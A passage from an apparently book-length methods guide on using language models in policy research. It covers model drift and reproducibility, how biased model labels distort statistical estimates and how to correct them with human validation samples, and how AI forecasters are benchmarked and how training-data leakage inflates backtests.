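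They also found that a low temperature biased their estimates of effect sizes by reducing the variation in the answers. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, so less variation can make an effect look much larger. For example, a difference of five points is an effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 25, but 0.5 if it is 10.

Simulated answers can also be stable over time and still be unlike people's. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) compares simulated subjects from April 2024 with a repeat that October. In one comparison, GPT-4's mean answer was 19.00 in both months with a standard deviation of zero, so every simulated subject gave the same answer both times. The results showed no drift, but they also lacked the disagreement between subjects that researchers usually run a study to measure.

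*Validating language models as study participants* (2025) criticises a common defence of simulated respondents, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then recommend it for questions that nobody has put to people. Reproducing those results doesn't establish that the simulated data give an unbiased estimate of the quantity the researcher wants. With the Bisbee data, for example, someone who checked only the averages would have approved the model, then used it to estimate coefficients that were often wrong.

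A successful validation check applies only to the model version that passed it. If a think tank validates simulated respondents against a real survey in March and the developer replaces the model in June, the March check provides little support for a result from July.

### Monthly reruns and the comparison with crowd workers

Bisbee and colleagues recorded one update, while Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) studied instability more systematically in *Replication for Language Models*. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Barrie and colleagues gave the same model the same labelling tasks over several months. Separately, they repeated a task many times and averaged the output. Results varied substantially in both exercises, enough to affect statistical estimates based on the labels and whether those estimates were significant. The repeats help show how much of the variation between months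 is ordinary sampling variation.

Barrie and colleagues judge a research method by whether others can regenerate its exact results and whether it depends on access to one particular tool. Ordinary data and code can reproduce exact results, but only in the same computing environment. Studies that use paid online crowd workers can't be reproduced exactly, because nobody can recruit the identical workers again. But other workers on another platform should produce similar labels overall, so the method doesn't depend on particular workers or a particular platform. Closed models do badly on both criteria, because their output varies and the company can change or withdraw them.

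The researchers then compared language models with crowd workers in repeated rounds over several months. The results from every model except Llama varied more from round to round than the workers' results did. Llama, an open-weight model that the researchers had installed locally, gave results that varied less than the workers'.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of this but object that the comparison sets variation across several models against variation within a single pool of workers, which will naturally vary less. A fairer test would compare several models with several pools. They point out that nobody knows whether labels from three new research assistants each month would be any steadier than the models'. They also argue that the Llama result undermines the general case against language models, since it suggests that the problem is mainly with closed ones.

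The first objection is convincing wherever the study combines several models. It is less convincing for repeated runs of one closed model, because the natural human comparison is a single pool of workers, also observed over several months. Even then, the comparison may favour the workers. Crowd coding usually combines several workers' labels for each text, which smooths out individual differences, so a fair comparison would also average the model's labels over several runs.

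The second objection is correct about drift, since a model stored on the researcher's own machine stays the same until the researcher replaces it. But other models may still give different answers from an unchanged copy of Llama, as they did about job exposure.

### Dated versions and saved replies

Using a dated model version and reporting its exact name takes little effort, and it prevents silent replacement for as long as the company keeps that version running. Exact repetition would also require a fixed computing environment, as Licht notes in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2026), but customers of a hosted service can't control that environment. Analysts also can't stop the company from retiring the version; they can only keep good records.

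The most useful record is the model's raw output. For each request, the analyst's script should save the prompt, the time, the full reply before it is converted into a label, and any version name the service returns with the reply. Ten runs of the council's hundred replies would produce a thousand short texts, which would fit in a small file and remain readable after the company withdrew the model.

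*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* argues that archives have handled similar problems before. Economists already use licensed software that outsiders can't inspect, and they call online services mostly to collect or encode data. Those calls produce discrete outputs that an archive can keep, such as a file of labels. The record of an agent's web searches doesn't fit that description well.

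Archiving detailed output lets critics test an author's choices without rerunning the models. Corti and Siraj's three models first classified each sentence by whether it was about the environment or climate. GPT-4o classified about 4 per cent of 23,932 sentences as on topic, compared with 23 per cent for Claude and 25 per cent for Gemini. The researchers left off-topic sentences out of a party's position score and counted them as zero when measuring how much attention the party gave the issue. They acknowledge that other rules might be reasonable. With the output for every sentence, a critic could try another rule in minutes. Corti and Siraj write that they archived the raw output, but their list of publicly available files includes results only for whole manifestos, along with the code and the prompt. A critic with only those files would have to run the sentences through the models again,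 if all three were still available.

### Open-weight models and preserved closed models

The owner of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Spirling warned that companies might change a closed model's training data, or their own business models, at any time. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, urge psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise what they report.

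Cost used to be a stronger objection to running open models. In 2023, Bisbee and colleagues pointed out that running one took more programming skill than using a closed model and required either a university's computing cluster or rented processors, which were scarce and expensive. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera now estimate the rent at $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models and tasks in their book. Models with 70 billion or more parameters are still difficult and expensive to run locally. Analysts can pay a company to host an open-weight model, but the company then controls the software, as it does with a closed model. If the service closes, though, someone else can still run the same parameters.

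The analyst should publish a digital fingerprint of the model file, because two files with the same model name may differ, for instance if someone has compressed one of them. Even with an exact copy, readers cannot tell why the model assigned a label. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera know of only one notable family of models, AI2's OLMo, whose developers are fully open about how they trained it.

Accuracy may also be a reason to use a closed model. If a closed model made half as many errors as the best open one when checked against the council's gold labels, repeatability alone would not justify using the open model. The analyst could publish the closed model's count with its saved output, and run the open model as a comparison that others can repeat. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera instead prefer open-weight models for the main analysis, with the latest closed model as an optional addition.

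Companies could preserve the models they retire, an idea Bisbee and colleagues raise. Storing the parameters would prevent their permanent loss, but outsiders couldn't repeat a finding unless the company also let them run the model. A promise to keep the model available would be more useful, particularly if it covered the dated version, the original settings and a stated number of years, but it would still depend on the company's survival and goodwill. Policy reports often stay in use for a decade, so an author shouldn't rely on such a promise instead of saving the output.

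### Repeating the calculation and repeating the run

Suppose a resident challenges the council's 60 per cent three years later. The council could respond with any of the checks in this table.

| Check | What a matching result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the count from the saved output | The published figure follows from that output | Whether the stated model and prompt produced the output, and whether the analyst discarded other runs |
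| Run the same model version and prompt again | The stated method produces a similar figure | Whether the labels are correct |
| Run a newer model with the same prompt | The figure doesn't depend on the old model | Whether both models make the same mistakes |
| Compare the saved labels with gold labels | The labels agree with trained people's judgement | Whether the council's definition of "support" was sensible |

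Recalculating the figure from the saved output is the easiest check and catches a common kind of error. If the script had counted three replies of "does not support" as support, the council could find the mistake in the saved output and correct the figure to 57 without using a model. But the saved output can't prove that it came from the model named in the report. An author could have edited it, or kept the most convenient of several runs. Running the same version again would test for this, provided the author had reported the normal spread between runs.

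Once the company has withdrawn the model, anyone repeating the labelling must use a different one. If a newer model gives 52, the resident may say that the original figure was wrong, and the council may say that the new model labels the replies differently. The difference between the figures can't settle this, but scoring both models' labels against the gold labels would show which model is more accurate. The council should therefore keep the gold labels as carefully as the model's output.

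A council that repeats the consultation every year can prepare for the model's retirement by running the old and new versions on the same replies while both are available. Suppose the old version estimates support at 60 per cent from this year's replies and the new version estimates it at 57. If the new version's estimate next year is 59 per cent, support among respondents has probably risen by about two points. Someone who compared only the two published figures, 60 and 59, would think it had fallen.

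## When model labels enter a statistical analysis

The council only needed a total, but many policy studies use a model's labels to compare groups or estimate an effect. An analyst might ask whether businesses object more often than residents, or whether one party's politicians are ruder than another's. These comparisons depend on which texts the model gets wrong as well as how many, so a model can label almost every text correctly and still produce a difference that doesn't exist.

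### A false gap from accurate labels

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 social media posts from each of two parties, and 20 per cent of each party's posts are uncivil. The model labels all of party B's posts correctly. It also finds all of party A's uncivil posts, but it wrongly flags 10 per cent of that party's civil posts, perhaps because party A writes a lot about violent crime. Party A has 800 civil posts, so the model wrongly flags 80 of them, and the party's measured rate of incivility is 28 per cent instead of 20. The analyst reports a gap of 8 percentage points when the true gap is zero.

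The usual checks would not reveal a problem. The model labels 96 per cent of the posts correctly, its F1 score is 0.91 and its kappa is 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 12 points, so the result is statistically significant. Collecting more posts would narrow the interval without correcting the error in the estimated gap.

If *t* is the true share of uncivil posts, *m* is the share of those that the model misses, and *f* is the share of civil posts that it wrongly flags, then

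measured share = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

For party A this gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If *f* were 0.1 for both parties, both measured shares would be 28 per cent and the gap would correctly be zero. If party A's true share were 30 per cent and *f* were still 0.1 for both, the measured shares would be 37 and 28 per cent, so a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 9. A real gap looks smaller when errors are equally common in both groups, but errors that are more common in one group can create a gap or reverse one, as happened with the exposure scores that changed the sign of county job estimates.

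The analyst can check for this problem by calculating error rates separately for each party, but an ordinary set of gold labels may be too small to show it. With 50 labelled posts from each party, about 40 per party would be civil. The analyst would expect four false flags among party A's civil posts and none among party B's, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

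### How often conclusions change

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera analysed about 2,900 tweets by members of Congress that people had already labelled as civil or uncivil. They regressed incivility on the member's party, chamber and gender. With the human labels, the coefficient for Republicans was negative, meaning that their tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats' when chamber and gender were held constant. They then replaced the human labels with labels from generative models, using ten combinations of model and prompt. All ten coefficients were positive, and eight were statistically significant.

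The most accurate of the ten missed 47 per cent of uncivil tweets and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of civil ones. Only RoBERTa, a smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on human-labelled tweets from the same dataset, matched the benchmark without correction. That training needs a large set of human labels, which analysts usually hope to avoid collecting by using a generative model.

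The reversal was not typical of all their data. In two other datasets, on foreign threats in news articles and on negative campaign adverts, labels from the best generative models gave estimates close to those from human labels, while labels from other models led to overestimates or underestimates.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a similar disagreement in a study of Russian economic news. The original study found that coverage tended to credit officials for good news more than it blamed them for bad news. When eight models relabelled the news fragments, two produced the opposite result. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-oss-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, disagreed on half of the fragments they classified.

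Eddie Yang and three co-authors relabelled the data from 14 political science papers with 15 models to find out how common such changes are. Yang (2025) reports that rerunning the original analyses with these labels often altered the conclusions. *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a set of reading notes on the study, puts the share at 37 per cent. This figure is second-hand, as Yang's own summary gives no percentage. It also counts any change in sign or significance, so an estimate whose p-value moved from 0.04 to 0.06 would count the same as one that changed sign.

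According to the longer notes in *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their mean. If the estimates followed a bell curve with that spread, about 30 per cent would have the opposite sign from the mean. The models agreed more when the evidence was explicit in the text than when the label required inference. Some of the original labels came from older software instead of people, so a conclusion that changed did not necessarily get worse.

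*Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, is a larger test with human labels for every text. The researchers had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same statistical conclusion as the human labels.

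GPT-4o did best. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26 per cent of the time. Where the human labels showed a difference, its labels showed none 32 per cent of the time and showed the opposite one 4 per cent of the time. The study's headline error rate of 31 per cent for the best models is the sum of these three figures divided by two, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference. It does not estimate how many published findings are wrong. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for conclusions drawn at random.

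High label accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, conclusions based on labels with an F1 score of 0.93 were wrong half the time. Even when analyses using GPT-4o's labels found a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was within 10 per cent of the estimate from human labels in only 2.7 per cent of cases. Mistakes were most common for borderline results, and the false positive rate approached 70 per cent when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05.

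Baumann and colleagues also calculated how often a dishonest researcher could get a wrong result by choosing among all 18 models and the five to seven prompts for each task. In 94 per cent of the comparisons with no true difference, at least one combination produced a false positive, and in 68 per cent of those with a real difference, at least one reversed it. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced the 94 per cent to about 70 per cent.

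These percentages probably overstate the risk with current models. GPT-4o is well out of date, and the researchers limited replies to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the label. About half the comparisons split texts by criteria such as whether they contained a particular keyword, which may be less meaningful than the comparisons a researcher would choose. But the incivility study used much newer models, including GPT-5.5, and its generative models still got the sign wrong.

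Some uses are more stable. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) reports that models' estimates of party positions on six policy dimensions typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys. A repeat three months later correlated above 0.95 with the first run, and open-weight models gave consistent results. Parties usually state their policies openly, so this may be an easier task than judging the tone of a tweet. But a correlation of 0.9 still leaves about 19 per cent of the variation unexplained. If the models placed governing parties too far to the right, for example, a study comparing government with opposition would be biased despite the high correlation.

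### When an analyst can use the labels directly

Ludwig and colleagues set out conditions for using model output in what they call estimation problems, where a researcher wants to know how something expressed in texts relates to something else. One of their examples is how the policy topic of a congressional bill relates to its sponsor's party. (Forecasting is a separate problem, whose main condition is that the model hasn't already seen the answers.)

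They ask the researcher to begin by describing how she would measure the texts if time and money were unlimited. Usually she or another expert would read every text carefully. The goal is the estimate that those measurements would produce. Using the model's labels directly in the analysis is guaranteed to give that estimate only if the model reproduces the expert's measurement for every text. The party example shows why a model that is right 96 per cent of the time does not meet this condition.

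The gap between the parties would be correct under the weaker condition that the model's average error is the same for both. But the analyst can't know this without human labels from each party, because people can't reliably predict the pattern of a model's mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers have to collect a small set of gold labels, called a validation sample, and use it to correct the estimate.

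### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

The correction starts with people labelling a random sample of the texts. The differences between their labels and the model's show how wrong the model is on average, including in each group. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use a method called design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues developed. In its simplest form, the formula is

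corrected label = model label + (*S* / π) × (human label − model label)

*S* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the text's chance of being selected. An unchecked text keeps the model's label. A checked text also keeps it if the person and the model agree, because the difference between their labels is zero.

Suppose people label a random 100 of each party's 1,000 posts, so π is 0.1. Party A's sample will contain about eight civil posts that the model flagged as uncivil. For each, the model's label is 1 and the human label is 0, so the corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. The formula subtracts ten because each mistake in the sample stands for about ten in the full set, so the −9 is meaningful only as part of the total, not as a label for one post. The model flagged 280 of party A's posts. The eight corrected labels add up to −72 and the other 272 still add up to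 272, so the total is 200, or 20 per cent of the party's posts. Party B's figure doesn't change, so the gap between the parties disappears.

In practice the sample might contain five or eleven mistakes instead of eight, and this uncertainty widens the confidence interval. The table shows the average result the analyst would get from each of four approaches.

| Labels used | Estimated gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
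|---|---|---|
| Human labels for all 2,000 posts | 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| Model labels only | 8 | 4 to 12 |
| Model labels corrected with 200 human labels | 0 | −6 to 6 |
| 200 human labels only | 0 | −11 to 11 |

The corrected interval is wider than the one from the model's labels alone, which is misleading because it doesn't account for the model's mistakes. The correction also makes better use of the 200 human labels than analysing them alone would. Still, an interval from −6 to 6 is consistent with a real gap of five points, so the analyst shouldn't report that the parties are equally civil.

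The sample has to be random, and the analyst has to know each post's chance of selection. The formula doesn't work if people label whichever posts are newest or easiest. The chances can differ between posts, so an analyst could check half of the posts that seem difficult and 5 per cent of the rest, then divide by 0.5 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. But every post has to have some chance of selection. If people check only the posts that the model flagged, they will never find the uncivil posts that it missed.

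The formula above corrects averages, so it works when the label is the outcome. If the label is an explanatory variable, as an exposure score usually is, the analyst also has to correct the regression's calculations, because they multiply the label by itself and by other variables.

### When the correction is worth making

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. With a random sample, the correction helps if the difference between the human and model labels has a lower variance than the human labels. In the party example, the variance of the human labels is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The variance of the difference is about 0.07 for party A and zero for party B, so the correction helps. But if a model's mistakes were split equally between false positives and false negatives, the variance of the difference would equal the share of posts it mislabelled.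 A model that mislabelled more than 16 per cent of posts would then make the interval wider than using the human labels alone. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that researchers can use the validation sample to check whether the correction would help before paying to label everything.

For their incivility data, the human labels alone would have been more useful than the corrected model labels. With 10 per cent of the tweets labelled by humans, using only those labels gave an interval about 25 percentage points wide. The interval was 30 points wide after correcting the best generative model's labels and 46 points wide after correcting the worst model's. The worst model had mislabelled 48 per cent of the tweets, with its errors concentrated on the party variable. The correction did move every estimate to within about two points of the benchmark.

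Researchers disagree about how often it helps to correct estimates based on model labels with a human-labelled validation sample. Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected estimates were often more precise than those from the validation sample alone. Yang reports that the correction needs at least 600 to 1,000 human labels to be worth the loss of precision. Baumann and colleagues found that one correction, Confidence-Driven Inference, brought false positives down to the expected 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels. However, corrections missed a larger share of real differences than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, but about 20 per cent were still wrong.

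The difference probably depends on the models and the tasks. A few hundred human labels can give a precise estimate when the model labels almost perfectly, as with bill topics, but not when it makes many errors, as with incivility. An analyst with a few thousand short texts should consider having people label them all. Using a model makes much more sense with a million texts, particularly if the question concerns small subgroups that a random sample would barely cover.

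### Combining several models

When one model's labels are unreliable, having several models vote works well only if they make different mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera measured the overlap between pairs of generative models by dividing the number of tweets that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52, compared with the 0.13 expected if the mistakes were unrelated. The five best combinations of model and prompt all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total, so a vote among them would have got all 298 wrong. RoBERTa labelled 182 of these correctly, but adding it to the vote would not have corrected them, because the other five would have outvoted it.

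Instead, the researchers used the human labels to set each model's weight. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human label from the labels of three open-weight models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. For each remaining tweet, the regression gave a probability that a person would call it uncivil, and they used this in place of the model label in the correction. An analyst who uses the same human labels to set the weights and correct the estimate should divide the labels into parts and predict each part with weights fitted on the others. Otherwise the combined model will look more accurate on the texts with human labels than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

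With human labels for 10 per cent of the tweets, this combination gave intervals 23 per cent narrower than the best single generative model did, and the researchers did not have to guess in advance which model would do best. But the intervals were about as wide as those from the human labels alone, so the three models added almost nothing for this question.

### Texts without one right label

The correction moves the estimate towards the human labels, so it carries over any bias in them. If the people labelling tweets can see each author's party and judge one party more harshly, the corrected gap will include their prejudice. Hiding the author's name and party would help, although labellers may still be able to infer the party from the text.

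There may also be no single correct label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, by Nakamura, Tan and Yean, most models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the seven tasks on which the three human coders agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. So when a model and a person disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. After the researchers clarified the codebook for one task, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An analyst who had used the earlier labels to correct a model would have moved it towards labels on which the coders barely agreed.

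Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between how much people agreed on a task and how often the model's labels led to a wrong conclusion. They had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so they couldn't measure the effect of those texts. Their finding does suggest that a model's labels can lead to wrong conclusions even when people find the right labels obvious.

When texts remain ambiguous under a good codebook, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a range by counting them all as negative, then all as positive. The council had 55 clear supporters and ten replies whose classification depended on how it treated conditional support, so its range would be 55 to 65 per cent. Comparisons are more sensitive to ambiguous texts. If 18 per cent of each party's posts were clearly uncivil and another 5 per cent were ambiguous, each party's share could be anywhere from 18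 to 23 per cent, and the gap between them could be up to five points in either direction.

People can estimate the range without reading every text. The researchers use disagreement among models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then have people check a random sample. They correct the predictions with the same formula as before, with "ambiguous or not" in place of the label. They advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, because missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, whereas including a clear one only makes it wider.

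### What readers need to judge a correction

A statement that the labels were "validated against human coding" gives readers little of the information they need. The incivility study could have made the same statement about any of its ten misleading sets of labels. An overall accuracy score is only slightly better, since it doesn't show whether errors were more common in one group.

For the party example, researchers could write a short, useful account. They would say that people labelled 200 of the 2,000 posts, 100 chosen at random from each party, without seeing the author's name or party. They would report that the model wrongly flagged eight of party A's 80 civil posts in the sample and none of party B's, and that it missed no uncivil posts from either. They would then give the uncorrected gap of 8 points, the corrected gap of zero with its interval, and the estimate from the human labels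 alone. Readers could compare the two gaps to see how much the conclusion depends on the correction, and use the human-only estimate to see whether the model added any precision.

The authors should also publish the codebook, the prompt, and how closely the people who applied the codebook agreed. Instructions for people often differ from those for a model, and readers need both to see whether the human and model labels measure the same thing. If the authors used the human labels to choose a model or prompt, they should say whether they used the same labels for the correction, since reusing them would make the model's errors look rarer than they are. Authors who tried several models should report the corrected estimate from each.

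A data file would let readers check the calculation. It needs one row for each text, with the model's label, the human label if there is one, the chance of selection, and the variables in the analysis. Readers could then recalculate the gap, compare error rates between groups the authors didn't consider, or try a different correction. The file doesn't have to include the texts, so authors can often share it even when the texts are confidential, as long as the other variables don't identify anyone.

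## Forecasts made by language models

Readers can check a model's labels by reading the texts it labelled, but they can't check a forecast until the outcome is known. If a council analyst asks a model whether road injuries will fall next year, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right until the year is over. Until then, readers have to judge it by the method used to produce it and that method's record on earlier questions.

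### From a question to a probability

The analyst first needs a question that will have a definite answer, so she asks whether police will record fewer than 40 injuries on the council's residential streets in 2027, rather than whether the streets will be safer. She also writes a resolution rule, which states where the final figure will come from, what counts as an injury and what happens if the police revise the number. If the police publish 39 in January and correct it to 41 in March, the rule determines whether the answer is yes or no.

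To make forecasts, a language model needs information from after its training cut-off, the date when its training data end. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a typical AI forecaster as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. The company Cassi AI makes one of the most accurate systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and recency.

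The software puts the question, the resolution rule and a summary of the news into a prompt. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes the prompt that its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That advice could lower the probability the model gives to any change, so it is part of the method.

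Repeated runs can give different probabilities, so many systems run the prompt several times or use several models. If five runs give the council 60, 66, 70, 72 and 92 per cent, the median is 70 and the mean is 72. Cassi's system instead has another model analyse the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produce the final number. The analyst may then adjust the result herself. If she knows a school will open on one of the streets, she might lower 70 per cent to 65.

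Metaculus surveyed 39 developers who had entered bots in its fall 2025 tournament. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concludes that differences in the scaffold matter much more when everyone uses leading models. Readers who know only the model's name therefore know little about how a forecast was produced.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

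Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If police record 36 injuries, the model's forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they record 44, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence makes the expected Brier score worse. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90 per cent will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50 per cent.

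Average Brier scores, where lower is better, can be a poor guide to skill at predicting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but reduces the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 and ranks higher. A ministry worried about floods or bank failures might prefer the first forecaster.

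Calibration alone also doesn't show whether a forecast is useful. If a papal election has 100 candidates, a forecaster who gives each a 1 per cent chance will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone predict the winner. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures.

### Models and skilled human forecasters

*Approaching human-level forecasting with language models* (Halawi et al., 2024) described an early forecasting system. The best systems have since roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, at least on questions that have a clear answer within a few months.

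ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others identified as unusually accurate. On its index, someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. An analyst who asks a chat assistant for a forecast therefore can't rely on the specialised systems' record.

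In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison more forcefully on the same grounds. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

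Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters can see the market's price when they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that someone who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on these questions. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

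The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair to them. But if a model's election forecast is a market price with a small adjustment, a policy report that cites the model and the market as two sources that agree would count the same evidence twice. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

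Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published ForecastBench score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder. So anyone who quotes a ForecastBench score should give its date.

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by asking bots and people the same questions in the same season. It hides the forecasts of its professional forecasters (Pros) so that bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. A team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the Pros (confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team's score was −20.03.

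The gap was smaller still in the latest tournament. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. But a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. "AI now forecasts as well as experts" is therefore a fair summary of only the best ten systems.

### When the answer is already in the data

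Tournaments take months, so researchers often backtest models instead, by testing them on questions about past events. They might ask a model to act as if it were January 2024 and predict what will happen by June. The results will overstate how well the model forecasts if the answer is in its training data or search results, a problem known as leakage.

If the council publishes a forecast about 2027 in 2026, leakage can affect the track record it cites in support, but not the forecast itself. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus analyses, says that several papers have used backtests to claim that models beat top human forecasters, but it doesn't accept those results as conclusive.

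Ludwig and colleagues set out the condition that a backtest has to meet. For each text in the test, they compare two probabilities:

P(in training data | in researcher's sample) / P(in training data) − 1

A test of a model's forecasts may oversample news headlines from its training data. The degree of oversampling is the share of sampled headlines that are in the training data, divided by the share of all headlines that are, minus 1. If 90 per cent of the sampled headlines and half of all headlines are in the training data, this equals 0.9 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.8. When the model also predicts better on headlines it was trained on, its measured accuracy will be too high. The test is valid if the degree of oversampling is zero or is unrelated to how well the model performs.

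In a test for leakage, GPT-4o was given descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2 per cent of the time for the House and 92.5 per cent for the Senate. Answering "no" every time would have been right slightly more often, 92.6 per cent of the time for the House and 94.0 per cent for the Senate, because so few bills passed.

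In a second test, which gave better evidence, the researchers supplied only the first half of each description, and GPT-4o completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction increased the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. A statement that the model "was instructed to use only information available at the time" therefore does not show that leakage was prevented.

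Ludwig and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa, who asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. Forecasts about economic policy have the same problem. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out that a model that reads a Federal Reserve statement from 2021 may remember that inflation then rose. Economic series are also short, so they may cover too few quarters to distinguish memory from forecasting skill.

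Search creates other routes for leakage. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The search engine probably ranked those pages highly because of what happened later, since few people outside the field had reason to look for the institute then. Even old pages can therefore hint at later events when a search engine selects them. Another search, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page about a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee didn't announce until October.

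The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 had asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question appears in a test given in 2025, a model can deduce from the date that the answer must be no, because a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons, as could at least 10 per cent in another dataset.

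Using only events after the model's training cut-off helps, but stated cut-offs are unreliable. GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers changed the cut-off to November in their prompt, the model gave the correct date of the meeting. They acknowledge that the date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

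The release date is safer, because a model can't have trained on text written after its release. Ludwig and colleagues trust the release date only for open-weight models, since a company may keep training a closed model after its release. Paleka and colleagues think the date works for most closed models too, because companies rarely change a numbered version after release. A dated version is probably good enough if the author also checks that the standing instructions don't contain newer facts. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly once included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cut-off.

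Even the figures used in a backtest may leak information from after the forecast date. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a model tested on the 2023 economy may receive growth rates that nobody had in 2023. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reconstructing the data as they stood at the time and listing every kind of leakage that remains.

### Rules on bots and disclosure

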